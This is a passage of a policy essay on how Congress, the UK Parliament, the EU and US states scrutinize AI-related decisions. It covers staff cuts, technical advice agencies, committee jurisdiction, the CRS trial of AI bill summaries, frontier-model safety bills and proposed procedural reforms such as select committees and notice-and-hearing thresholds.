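By this measure, oversight began to fall in the late 1980s. Hearing days recovered after the mid-1990s, but the number of officials who testified kept falling. Until 1982, fewer than a fifth of the hearings had no executive branch witness, compared with almost 60% in 2017–18. The committee also gave recurring subjects less scrutiny. In the 1981–82 Congress, it spent five days on the Energy Department's budget and heard from eight officials. The energy secretary was the only witness at 13 of its 15 hearings on that budget between 1999 and 2018.

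The decline began several years before the 1995 staff cuts, so those cuts cannot have started it, though they may have made it worse. It also continued whether or not the president's party controlled the House. MacDonald studied only one committee and did not try to explain the decline.

His measure, like Reynolds and Maehr's count, would miss a hearing where legislators questioned only AI executives. But it suits decisions such as the H200 rule, which only officials could fully explain.

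### Technical advice since 1995

Congress once had an agency, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), to help members understand science and technology. It opened in the early 1970s and had 143 staff by the early 1990s. An advisory council from industry, universities and elsewhere helped set its research agenda, and panels of outside experts advised on each report. During the debates over the Clean Air Act, OTA wrote a report on air pollution and used models to help committees in both chambers see what different provisions would do, according to the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University.

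Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995. The new Republican majority had promised a smaller government and started with Congress's own budget. Critics also complained that OTA's reports took too long and duplicated others' work, and some Republicans thought it favored Democrats. But Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who had served on its board, called it "one of the few truly neutral sources of information for the Congress".

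GAO now does much of this work. Its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team writes short explainers and detailed studies of new technologies, and helps committees oversee federal science programs. The team grew from 49 people in 2019 to 157 in August 2023, more than OTA had in its last years. Between 2019 and 2022 it produced 46 assessments and explainers.

Congress has therefore had some technical advice since 1995. But most of the team's work answers specific requests from members, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Creating a Science and Technology Hub in Congress*. If no member asks about a danger, the team may not study it. A finished study also needs someone on a committee to read it and turn it into questions or an amendment. House Science Committee staff fell by nearly 45% between 1994 and 2016, and CRS no longer lends its experts to committees as it once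 did.

### An AI test at the Congressional Research Service

AI might make up for some of the missing staff. The Committee on House Administration, which manages the chamber's internal affairs, held a hearing on the idea on June 25, 2026 (*The Congressional Research Service and the Future of AI-Enabled Policy Analysis* (2026)). The Congressional Research Service (CRS) writes summaries of bills and has a backlog of thousands. Its director, Karen Donfried, told members that CRS had tested six AI models over two years on about 1,000 bills, and fewer than 3% of the results met its standards (FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026)).

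Legis1 also reported the 3% figure and gave the number of AI summaries as 3,000, which would mean that fewer than 90 passed. The Committee on House Administration's own excerpts, *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*, confirm that all six models failed but do not include the percentage.

CRS required each summary to be accurate, coherent, relevant and objective, so the figure is not an accuracy rate, because an accurate summary could still fail. It also doesn't measure what the best models could do by June 2026, because the tests covered two years in which AI improved quickly, and neither news report gives separate results for each model.

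Wilson had argued that spring, in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, that CRS was asking too much and that demanding perfect accuracy would leave expensive tools unused. Wilson works for POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff to use AI. CRS has good reason to be strict, since members of both parties rely on its work without checking it. Donfried described a compromise in which AI would identify the bills about to reach the floor and analysts would write the summaries.

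Congressional staff were already using AI. The day before the hearing, Representative Anna Paulina Luna said "most staff" used it, after one of her amendment summaries reached the Rules Committee with the words "Claude responded" in it. Wilson found that staff were often unsure what the House allowed. The House's AI center had no staff or budget of its own, and security reviews of new tools could take more than a year.

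CRS asked for $1.6 million a year for better models and five AI specialists. The request is one of the smaller AI questions before Congress, and members found it easy to discuss. One asked a chatbot during the hearing whether AI should replace CRS and read out its answer, "probably not". But the committee's job is to run the House, so the hearing probably took little time from larger AI questions. Better summaries would also help members with every other subject. Donfried said, though, that most of the backlog was bills that never reached the floor, so clearing it would not have helped a member who had one night to read the bill containing the moratorium.

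### Which committee is responsible for AI?

Each chamber divides subjects among its committees, and neither has a standing committee for AI. A committee usually deals with AI when AI affects a subject it already handles, such as weapons or copyright. The table lists the main committees for six AI questions, with Petersen and Wolanin's count of each Senate committee's staff. The counts include staff for all of a committee's work, not just AI.

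| AI question | House committee | Senate committee | Senate committee staff, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip exports | Foreign Affairs | Banking | 50 |
| Military uses | Armed Services | Armed Services | 52 |
| Consumer protection and online harms | Energy and Commerce | Commerce | 71 |
| Copyright and criminal law | Judiciary | Judiciary | 136 |
| Uses in federal agencies | Oversight | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | 105 |
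| Work and schools | Education and Workforce | Health, Education, Labor and Pensions | 94 |

The House and Senate don't always divide subjects the same way. A House aide who specializes in chip exports works for a committee on foreign policy, while their Senate counterpart works for one that also handles banking and housing. In the House, a bill that touches several subjects can go to several committees, and any of them can delay it.

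Dividing AI among committees favors narrow questions, whether or not they are small. The Take It Down Act fell under one committee in each chamber. A bill on frontier models might involve consumer protection, national security, energy and state law, and each committee responsible would need someone who understood the models. The dispute over who should lead on AI was still holding up legislation in November 2026.

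Dividing the work among committees also has advantages. The Armed Services committees know far more about weapons than a new AI committee would, and a member who is blocked in one committee can try another. Blackburn, for example, could criticize the moratorium at a Judiciary subcommittee's hearing, where Cruz did not control the agenda.

### Would more staff change what committees examine?

A shortage of staff explains why committees examine less of everything, but not why they would neglect large questions in particular. A committee with half the staff could halve its work on every subject, and each subject would still get the same share of the committee's work.

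Losing staff time can shift a committee towards narrow questions if broad ones need much more preparation. Suppose a narrow question takes 100 hours of staff work and a broad one takes 400. A committee with 600 hours can prepare for one broad question and two narrow ones. If it loses 40% of its staff time, it has 360 hours, enough for three narrow questions but not for the broad one. It now examines more narrow questions than before, even though nobody on the committee thinks the broad one matters less. If both kinds took 100 hours, the committee could start with the most important.

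Some large AI questions probably do require this kind of learning before a committee can examine them. A committee that wants to require safety tests for frontier models has to know what the tests can detect and who could run them. A poor understanding of technology can also be expensive. Congress spent nearly $1 billion between 2005 and 2011 on a "virtual fence" of cameras, radars and sensors on the US border, according to the Brennan Center. Boeing, which built the fence, assured members in 2007 that the technology was "proven", but it did not work properly. A larger technical staff might have challenged that claim earlier, though members would still have had to listen to them.

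Lack of expertise is a poor explanation for how Congress handled the moratorium on state AI laws. Members needed time and a separate vote to consider whether to block state laws for ten years, but they didn't need to know how a neural network works. Expertise can also improve a member's reasons without changing their vote. Obernolte defended the moratorium. He has a master's degree in AI and once complained of having to tell colleagues that the main danger is not "evil robots with red lasers".

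Chip exports are a more technical subject, but legislators gave them some of the closest attention of any AI question in 2025 and 2026. An established committee in each chamber handled them, and members of both parties cared about competition with China. These advantages seem to have mattered more than how technical the subject was.

Committees might not spend extra staff time on neglected questions. Each party hires its own committee staff and can use their extra time to prepare attacks on the other side. The Brennan Center describes a 2017 House Science subcommittee hearing on climate change at which three witnesses doubted the scientific consensus. A Democratic aide said their side responded by looking for the loudest witness it could find, because "you have to fight fire with fire". With larger staffs, both parties could have spent more time preparing for the same argument. Support agency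 staff are less likely to be used this way because they have to be nonpartisan, but they cannot call a hearing or offer an amendment.

Some evidence suggests that capacity helps. MacDonald cites a study of a federal disability program by Cody Drolc and Lael Keiser, who found that state legislatures with more capacity for oversight could get an agency to improve after it performed poorly, provided the agency was capable of doing better.

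The Senate has about 12 committee staff for each senator, while the House has fewer than three for each representative. The Senate, not the House, removed the moratorium, but the difference in staff may have mattered little because senators also had more time and could force a separate vote.

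## Do other legislatures show the same pattern?

The House and Senate differ in too many ways for a comparison to show what saved the state AI laws, and other legislatures differ from Congress in even more ways. But in the UK, two AI questions went through Parliament in the same bill, which makes them easier to compare.

### Copyright and automated decisions in the UK

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 began in the House of Lords in October 2024. It covers subjects from open banking to health service records, and clause 80 loosened the rules on automated decisions. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision-making in the Data (Use and Access) Bill* gives the examples of software rejecting a loan application or turning down a job applicant. The old law generally prohibited decisions with legal or similarly serious effects from being made without human involvement. According to 5Rights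 Foundation's *Data Use and Access Bill 2024* (2024), the clause kept that ban only for decisions based on "special category" data, such as health or ethnicity. For other decisions, organizations have to tell people what the software decided and let them contest it or ask for a human to intervene. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, objected that this left individuals to enforce their rights when companies should have to justify automation (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, a copy of the official record).

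The bill originally contained nothing on copyright. AI companies had trained models on books, music and pictures without permission, and the government was consulting separately on whether to change copyright law. Baroness Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords without a party, used the bill to demand that the companies disclose whose work they had used. The minister, Baroness Jones, replied that the bill "does nothing to weaken copyright law". The copyright dispute was about something the government had left out of the bill, whereas clause 80 changed existing law.

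Neither question was small. Kidron told the Lords that the creative industries employed 2.4 million people and were worth £126 billion. Automated decisions can affect anyone who applies for a loan or a job. A person can, at least in principle, challenge a wrong automated decision, but a company cannot easily remove a novel from a model it has already trained.

The Lords paid more attention to copyright than to automated decisions. On January 21, 2025, peers voted 112 to 79 against an amendment that would have required AI used in automated decisions to follow principles such as fairness and transparency, according to UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025). A week later they backed Kidron on copyright by 145 to 126, as Alliance News' *UK government defeat in Lords over protecting copyright from AI* (2025) reported. In May they voted for copyright protections a third time,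 by 287 to 118, according to PYMNTS. Turnout rose from 191 peers on automated decisions to 271 and then 405 on copyright.

Turnout measures interest better than scrutiny, and adding up the speaking time in Hansard, Parliament's official record, would be a better test. *UK's Data (Use and Access) Bill passes the Lords despite AI concerns*, by the law firm Matheson, says that the "vast majority of the debate" was about AI and the creative industries, but this is the firm's impression and may include the argument outside Parliament.

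Peers debated clause 80 in committee on December 16, 2024, three days after discussing automated decisions in a separate bill. Lord Knight called the earlier session a "rehearsal" and kept his remarks short, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2024). The previous government had also proposed a similar change, so some of the work had been done before the bill.

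The legislation was hard to follow. At the same sitting, Lord Thomas, a former head of the judiciary in England and Wales, called it "ghastly" and asked for a first clause setting out its principles in plain terms (Parallel Parliament's *Grand Committee*, 2024). The copyright problem was easier to picture. Baroness Benjamin, a former children's television presenter, told peers that a woman in a supermarket had recognized her by her voice. She feared that an AI company could copy a recognizable voice like hers for an advertisement without asking.

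But ease of understanding probably isn't the whole explanation, because a loan refused by a computer is also easy to picture. Writers and musicians knew that companies were using their work, and they had trade bodies and famous names to speak for them. A rejected applicant may never learn that software made the decision. Campaigners did write to the Commons committee about clause 80, but they had no comparable group of voters behind them. Their letter, *Data Use and Access Bill*, called the old rule the "keystone AI safeguard".

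### Five weeks of copyright votes

When the two houses disagree, they send a bill back and forth until one gives way, a process the British call ping-pong. The government had a large majority in the Commons but none in the Lords. Kidron complained that the Commons had overturned one of her amendments in 38 minutes (Parallel Parliament, *Commons Reason*, 2025). In the same debate, Lord Russell counted 14 bills since 1997 that had started in the Lords and gone back and forth three or more times, so the dispute was unusual but not unprecedented.

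It ended on June 11, after about five weeks. The government had scheduled the last round for the dinner break, and Lord Forsyth, a Conservative, told the Lords that this was "just not right" (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025)).

Kidron did not get a duty to disclose. According to Hogan Lovells' *UK Data (Use and Access) Bill copyright clauses finally agreed* (2025), the government had to publish an economic impact assessment within nine months and report on the use of copyright works in AI development. Ministers had first offered twelve months, and during the dispute they agreed to extend the report to enforcement and AI systems developed abroad. This was a modest result for so many votes, but it gave Parliament a date to return to the question.

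### Regulations that Parliament cannot amend

Clause 80 also lets ministers specify by regulation when a human has been meaningfully involved in a decision. A regulation could settle, for example, whether an official who approves hundreds of the software's recommendations a day without reading them counts as meaningfully involved. That ruling might matter to more people than much of what peers debated in the bill.

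Both houses must approve a regulation of this kind. In the Commons, a small committee usually debates it for at most 90 minutes, and members can accept or reject the text but not amend it. Many other regulations take effect without a vote. Either house can reject one, usually within 40 days, but the government controls most of the Commons timetable and need not make time for a debate. The Commons last rejected a regulation in 1979.

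Ministers make thousands of regulations a year, and committees sift them for problems. Many are too routine to need a day's debate in Parliament. But the Hansard Society's complaint about regulations still applies, because the 90-minute limit on debate is the same whether a regulation updates a fee or sets the rules for when software may act alone.

### The EU's race against its own deadline

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing. The rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to several parts of the law.

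The European Commission did not assess the proposal's impact separately because it considered the changes "technical in nature". Niestadt (2026) points out in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, that EU guidelines call for an assessment when the Commission has a choice between policies. The Commission itself estimated that the changes could save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of the savings would come from ending companies' duty to teach their staff about AI.

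The European Ombudsman has found maladministration in how the Commission prepared three other sets of "urgent" proposals (*Ombudsman finds maladministration in how Commission prepared urgent legislative proposals*). None concerned AI, but they suggest that the missing assessment was not an isolated case.

In January 2026 the European Parliament planned to take its time over the AI omnibus bill (Electron Libre, *AI Act Omnibus*). By March, *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) called the bill "a high-speed train" and reported doubts about whether the two lead committees could take account of other committees' opinions. Those two committees approved their report on March 18 by 101 votes to 9. Eight days later the full Parliament adopted its position by 569 to 45 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*). According to Szczepanski,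 the full chamber held no debate at this stage.

The bill went through the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, although critics described it as fast-tracked. At one committee's hearing on the wider digital package, the MEP Michael McNamara said that many of the changes matched requests from large American technology companies (IAPP's *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism*). Members also proposed many amendments in committee, and one volume of them, the European Parliament's *Amendments 318*, runs to number 450.

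Negotiators from Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then had to agree on one text. A session in April failed after twelve hours, and Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI omnibus negotiations with far right* blamed the largest center-right group. The negotiators reached a deal early on May 7. The table compares it with the Commission's proposal.

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Final law |
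|---|---|---|
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | Apply six months after standards are ready, by December 2, 2027 at the latest | Apply from December 2, 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI built into products | Apply a year after standards are ready, by August 2, 2028 at the latest | Apply from August 2, 2028 |
| Registering systems that companies judge not to be high-risk | No longer required | Required in a simpler form |
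| Using sensitive personal data to correct bias | Allowed exceptionally, with safeguards | Allowed only where strictly necessary |
| AI in machinery | No exemption | Only machinery safety rules apply |
| "Nudifier" tools that make fake sexual images | No ban | Banned |

Parliament and the Council changed the text substantively, which the majority at the Take It Down Act's House markup had refused to do. They restored two safeguards and replaced a moving deadline with a fixed one. They also gave machinery makers an exemption, so scrutiny did not always make the rules stricter.

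The full Parliament approved the deal on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that a motion to reject it had failed and that MEPs did not vote on amendments from one conservative group. The law appeared in the EU's official journal on July 24 and took effect three days later (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)), less than a week before the old deadline.

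That deadline weakened members' bargaining position. If they had rejected the deal or taken another two months over it, companies would have faced rules without the standards they needed to follow them. This made it reasonable to delay the rules, but it also made the rest of the package harder to refuse. Although McNamara was one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on this package, he objected to omnibus bills for this kind of reason in *Op-ed* (2026), writing that lawmakers can use them to "quietly erode hard-won protections".

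McNamara was proudest of the nudifier ban. In *Legislating in the age of AI*, he recalls opponents who said the AI Act was the wrong place for it. Fake sexual images are a narrower subject than high-risk AI, but the ban did not displace other issues, since members also spent months on the deadlines and exemptions.

### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

American states have produced the clearest counterexamples to the idea that legislatures neglect large AI questions. In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths.

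Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill, while the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Committees in both chambers considered it over about seven months. In August, after Anthropic and others had criticized the text, Wiener dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. The legislature passed the amended bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not people used them for anything risky.

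Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener drew on their report for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and protects employees who raise concerns. It omits the vetoed bill's shutdown requirement. People who worry most about catastrophe may consider the new law too weak, but both sides had almost twenty months to argue over actual wording.

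New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, passed the legislature in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after she and the sponsors negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law. Those changes did not come from a committee, so the act is weaker evidence of legislative scrutiny than the California bills.

Wiener and Bores each had a complete text and stayed with it through months of opposition. Because the bills were standalone, legislators could oppose them without giving up a tax cut. The $100 million threshold also gave critics something specific to attack. And the companies had lawyers who could test every clause, which probably improved the scrutiny even when they aimed to defeat the bill. Both states had all of these conditions, so comparing them doesn't reveal which mattered most.

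### What states usually enact

Most state AI bills are narrower. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counts 1,208 AI bills and 145 new laws in 2025, up from 635 bills and 99 laws in 2024. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) uses a different count, with 159 AI laws enacted in 2025 and another 109 by July 1, 2026. Of those 109, fourteen regulated companion chatbots, which are designed to act as friends or partners, and at least six restricted health insurers' use of AI. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) describes a wider move away from broad AI laws toward bills on particular harms.

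In the first half of 2026, only the Illinois legislature passed a full frontier safety bill. The bill adds yearly outside audits from 2028, and OpenAI supported it after opposing similar bills, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). OpenAI argued that a few large states can set a standard that the whole market follows. If so, counting laws exaggerates the neglect of frontier models, because a safety framework that a developer publishes for California is available to everyone, while a chatbot law protects only one state's residents.

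Federal pressure may also have pushed states toward narrower subjects. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws left room for rules on child safety and data centers. Twenty-nine states had enacted an AI law in 2026 by July 1, compared with 39 by the same date in 2025. Babwah Brennen thinks the order helped shape the mix of subjects, though chatbots and data centers would probably have drawn attention anyway.

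### Time, separate votes and organized groups

The British and European measures each took about seven and a half months, and SB 1047 took slightly less. Close examination probably requires months, and the House gave the ban on state AI laws only days. But time cannot explain why peers turned out for copyright and not for automated decisions, since both were in the same bill.

That bill also shows that a large question does not need a bill of its own. Peers could vote on copyright separately, though the rest of the bill had little to do with it. MEPs had a similar freedom in March but much less in June, when they were voting on a finished deal. House members who opposed the ban on state AI laws never got a separate floor vote on it.

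The British comparison gives some support to the view that organized groups draw attention, because both questions had the same legislature, rules and timetable. But it is not a clean test, because the two largest parties had each proposed looser rules on automated decisions while in government, whereas the copyright dispute divided Labour's members.

The size of an AI question explains little about how closely legislatures scrutinize it. California spent longer on catastrophic risk than most legislatures spend on anything to do with AI. All three settings share a different pattern, in which legislators strengthened protections against harms with visible victims while weakening or delaying protections against harms whose victims are hidden. The British act created new offenses for sexual deepfakes and loosened the rules on automated decisions. The EU banned nudifiers and postponed its rules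 for software used in hiring and credit. American states passed chatbot laws while Colorado cut back its 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination.

Business opposition could help explain this pattern. Rules on automated decisions impose costs on many ordinary businesses, which have good reason to organize against them, while few companies will publicly defend a nudifier. Reliance on fire alarms could also explain the pattern, but Colorado's legislators can hardly have overlooked their law, since they had argued over it for years before they changed it.

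## Which procedural reforms would move attention to the larger decisions?

In November 2026 Senate Democrats were arguing about whether AI should have its own committee. Democrats had just won both chambers for the Congress that convenes in January 2027, and they hoped to set guardrails on AI quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). A new committee is only one of the proposed procedural reforms. These reforms address different causes of neglect, so one that would have exposed the ban on state AI laws to scrutiny might do nothing about the neglect of chip exports.

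### A committee for AI

A chamber can create a select committee for a particular subject, often for a limited time. Obernolte, a Republican, told Axios (2025) that he was pushing for one on AI in the House. In September 2026, two Democratic senators asked for one in the Senate. Ruben Gallego wanted it to have leaders from both parties, subpoena power and a duty to recommend legislation (Sen. Gallego's office, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). Ben Ray Luján thought Congress needed a dedicated body to keep pace with the technology (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

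Senator John Hickenlooper took up the idea in a November 19 letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the two candidates for Senate majority leader. He suggested a select committee that would "complement the work of our other relevant committees" (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He also hoped the committee would help make Democrats the party that Americans trust on AI, a goal that may not help win Republican support.

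Van Hollen proposed a joint committee, with members from both chambers, to develop bipartisan legislation because he said AI touches every standing committee in the Senate (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Existing committees would keep overseeing the industry. Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues more narrowly that a joint committee is the most likely way to get action on AI systems that do their own research and development.

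The Senate can create a select committee by passing a resolution, while a joint committee also needs the House to agree. The resolution would set the committee's size, budget and subpoena power, and decide whether it could send bills to the floor. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 seats, but opponents could filibuster the resolution, and even 56 Democrats would need four Republicans to end debate.

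A new committee would address divided responsibility. But if it could not send bills to the floor, a bill on frontier models would still go to the committees that have been fighting over AI. Their leaders have reasons to resist a rival. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, announced his own AI framework there in 2025. Cantwell, its senior Democrat and next in line to chair it, published hers in October 2026, with a federal role in testing AI, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). This is partly a fight over jurisdiction, but a new committee would also have to hire staff and learn the subject while Commerce already had a plan to work on.

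House Democrats included such people when they set up a party commission on AI for 2026. They made Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrats on the Science and the Energy and Commerce committees, co-chairs because of those posts (Rep. Lofgren's office (2025)). A party commission can develop policy, but it has no official power to subpoena a company or amend a bill.

Schumer beat Van Hollen on December 1 to remain Democratic leader, according to MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). Before the vote, his spokesperson told Newsweek that Schumer was preparing an AI agenda with the incoming committee chairs, which suggests that existing committees will lead at first. A new committee remained possible. Senator Elissa Slotkin was still calling on December 7 for a joint committee "with full power to pass laws" (Slotkin,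 2026), but neither chamber appeared to have agreed to create one. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that two Democrats and a Republican in the House were starting an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a voluntary group of members that cannot hold official hearings.

Slotkin's model is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, created in 1946. It could send bills to both chambers, and the agency in charge of nuclear energy had to keep it informed. Other temporary or special bodies have had much less power.

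| Body | Main power | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1946–77 | Send bills to both chambers | Shaped the main nuclear laws; critics thought it too close to the industry |
| Senate's Church Committee on intelligence abuses, 1975–76 | Investigate, with subpoenas | Led to permanent intelligence committees and a 1978 surveillance law |
| Joint Select Committee on Deficit Reduction, 2011 | Propose a bill with a guaranteed vote | Members could not agree on a bill |
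| House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress, 2019–23 | Recommend changes | Made 202 recommendations, many of which the House adopted |
| House AI task force, 2024 | Recommend policy | Published a report in December 2024 |

The AI task force had 24 members from both parties and could not write legislation, according to GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force*. It advised Congress to study preemption, but five months later the House passed the ban on state AI laws without such a study. Congress could likewise ignore the advice of a select committee without legislative power. The 2011 committee was guaranteed a vote, but this didn't help because its twelve members could not agree on a text.

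Research on oversight partly supports Hickenlooper's idea of adding a committee alongside the existing ones. Feinstein recommends letting several committees oversee the same agency, because a single committee can block a hearing it does not want. Giving a joint committee exclusive control of AI would remove that protection, and the nuclear committee's closeness to its industry shows the danger. Feinstein also warns against letting members choose their own committees, since volunteers may not share the whole chamber's views. An AI committee would probably attract members who already felt strongly about AI.

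### Time to read and separate votes

A minimum reading period gives members time to learn what a bill says by barring a vote until a set time after leaders publish the final version. House rules already require 72 hours for most bills. But the Rules Committee can propose a waiver and a simple majority can approve it, so the leaders the rule is meant to restrain can usually set it aside.

Some states make this harder. California's constitution has required 72 hours between the final text and the vote since 2016, with an exception for emergencies declared by the governor. New York's requires three days, but governors have regularly waived them with a "message of necessity".

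A 72-hour rule probably would not have exposed the AI moratorium, because the clause had already been public for eleven days when Greene voted for it without knowing it was there. The rule would have given members more time only with the late changes. To finish a thousand-page bill in 72 hours, a member would also have to read about 14 pages an hour without sleeping. Reading periods probably help most when someone outside Congress reads the text and tells members what is in it, as state legislatures did with the moratorium. They also delay bills, which can be serious in an emergency and gives opponents time to organize against a fragile agreement.

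Another reform is a single-subject rule, which limits each bill to one subject. Most state constitutions have one, and a court can strike down a law that breaks it. Congress has no such rule. If it did, House leaders would have had to separate the moratorium from the tax cuts.

It is hard to decide what counts as a single subject. "Artificial intelligence" would cover both the FRONTIER Act's safety requirements and its override of state laws, even though many members want only one of them. A narrower definition would separate them but might destroy a compromise that could pass. In *Aggressive Enforcement of the Single Subject Rule* (2010), John Matsusaka and Richard Hasen examined how judges in five states applied the rule to ballot initiatives. In states that enforced it strictly, judges upheld 83% of initiatives when their party affiliation suggested they agreed with the policy and 42%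 when it suggested they disagreed. Judges might treat ordinary bills differently, but a vague rule allows their politics to influence their rulings.

A guaranteed separate vote might achieve much of the same with fewer drawbacks. If a tenth of the House, or 44 members, could demand a vote on any one clause, leaders could keep their package together but could not prevent a separate vote on the AI clause. A limit of five such votes per bill would stop opponents from demanding hundreds. The moratorium lost in the Senate after senators forced a separate vote on it, though Blackburn had also withdrawn her support by then. Leaders could still waive the rule, or avoid it by writing the tax cuts and the AI clause as one inseparable paragraph.

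### Notice and hearings above a threshold

Neither reform would have applied to the chip decisions, because no bill was involved. Congress could copy its procedure for arms sales for those decisions. The president must notify Congress before completing a large sale, usually 30 days ahead, or 15 for NATO members and a few other close allies. For many years, the thresholds for most countries were $14 million for major equipment and $50 million for a whole package. Members can then propose a resolution to stop the sale, and a single senator can force a vote on it.

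Congress has never stopped a sale with such a resolution, because the president can veto it, as Trump did three times in 2019. The procedure seems to have more effect before the formal notice, when the State Department shows planned sales to the leaders of the foreign affairs committees, who can ask for changes or delay a sale while officials still have time to alter it.

Presidents can also bypass the procedure. In May 2019 the Trump administration declared an emergency and skipped the waiting period for $8.1 billion in sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. The State Department's inspector general later reported that since January 2017 the department had also approved 4,221 transfers below the thresholds involving Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, worth about $11.2 billion in total and under $3 million each on average. Congress received no formal notice of these transfers,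 though many may have been ordinary small orders.

A compulsory hearing takes more effort than giving notice, and it is worth holding only if hearings change what agencies do. Feinstein provides the best evidence that they can. He collected 14,431 agency "infractions", which are criticisms of how agencies ran programs, enforced rules or managed staff, from inspectors general, GAO's lists of agencies' top challenges, and newspaper editorials. He then recorded whether Congress held a hearing on each infraction within a year and whether the infraction reappeared in the next year's data. Infractions that got a hearing were 18.5% less likely to recur than otherwise similar ones that did not.

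In an average year, agencies committed 656 infractions, of which 239 continued or recurred. Feinstein estimates that hearings prevented another 47 from continuing or recurring. The article also says that hearings changed agency behavior for 18.5% of infractions, which, taken literally, is a larger effect. If 40% of similar infractions would recur without a hearing, an 18.5% reduction would lower that rate to about 33%, while the literal reading, a drop of 18.5 percentage points, would lower it to 21.5%.

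In one of Feinstein's cases, Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to build a system for collecting accident claims by mid-2002, after failed Firestone tires had killed more than a hundred people. The agency fell behind. Members of a House subcommittee criticized its administrator at a hearing that year, and the agency finished the first phase nine months later. The same subcommittee oversaw the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which consumer groups were also criticizing heavily, but held no hearing on it that year.

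Feinstein attributes such gaps to committees avoiding hearings that might lead the full chamber to pass a law the committees don't want. Compulsory hearings would address this cause directly. But Feinstein also argues that agencies respond to hearings because they fear legislation, and a committee that holds a hearing only because it must poses little threat. The 18.5% figure comes from hearings that committees chose to hold, so compulsory ones may have less effect.

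The study has other limits. An infraction can disappear from the data because an editorial writer lost interest, even if the agency changed nothing. Feinstein compared similar infractions, but committees chose which ones got hearings, and agencies may have been readier to fix those. The study covers only government agencies, not AI companies, and only infractions that had already attracted criticism, so it doesn't show whether hearings help with decisions that nobody has noticed.

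Members can also force attention without a numerical threshold. The Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden, Senate Democrats Take Action to Roll Back Trump AI Care Denial* describes an attempt to force a Senate vote on an experiment in Medicare, the federal health program for older people. The experiment uses AI to help approve or deny certain medical services in six states. Senators could act without waiting for patients to complain, but unlike a threshold, this approach depended on someone in the Senate caring about the subject.

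### One rule applied to three decisions

A threshold based only on money would miss many AI decisions, since a clause that blocks state laws may cost the government nothing. Suppose instead that Congress required 30 days' public notice of the full text, and a hearing within those 30 days, for any federal decision on AI that

- commits at least $500 million, or
- removes or weakens a legal restriction that applies in more than one state.

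The notice would have to come before each chamber's final vote on a bill, or before an agency's decision took effect.

| Decision | At least $500 million? | Weakens a restriction? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on state AI laws, May 2025 | No, taken by itself | Yes | Caught: no House vote before June 10 |
| Sales of H200 chips to China, January 2026 | No federal spending | Yes | Caught: no effect before February 14 |
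| Defense agreements with four AI companies, June–July 2025 | No, up to $200 million each | No | Missed |

The rule would have delayed the House vote on the moratorium by almost three weeks and put the hearing before the markup instead of after it. Leaders in a hurry to pass the tax cuts would probably have dropped the moratorium clause or waived the rule. A chamber can change its own procedure by majority vote, so the rule would bind Congress less firmly than a statute can bind an agency.

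Thirty days' notice of the text would have helped less with the chip policy, since Trump had announced it in advance and a House committee questioned an official before any sales. But witnesses could have examined the limit on shipments and the plan for outside laboratories while officials were still free to change both.

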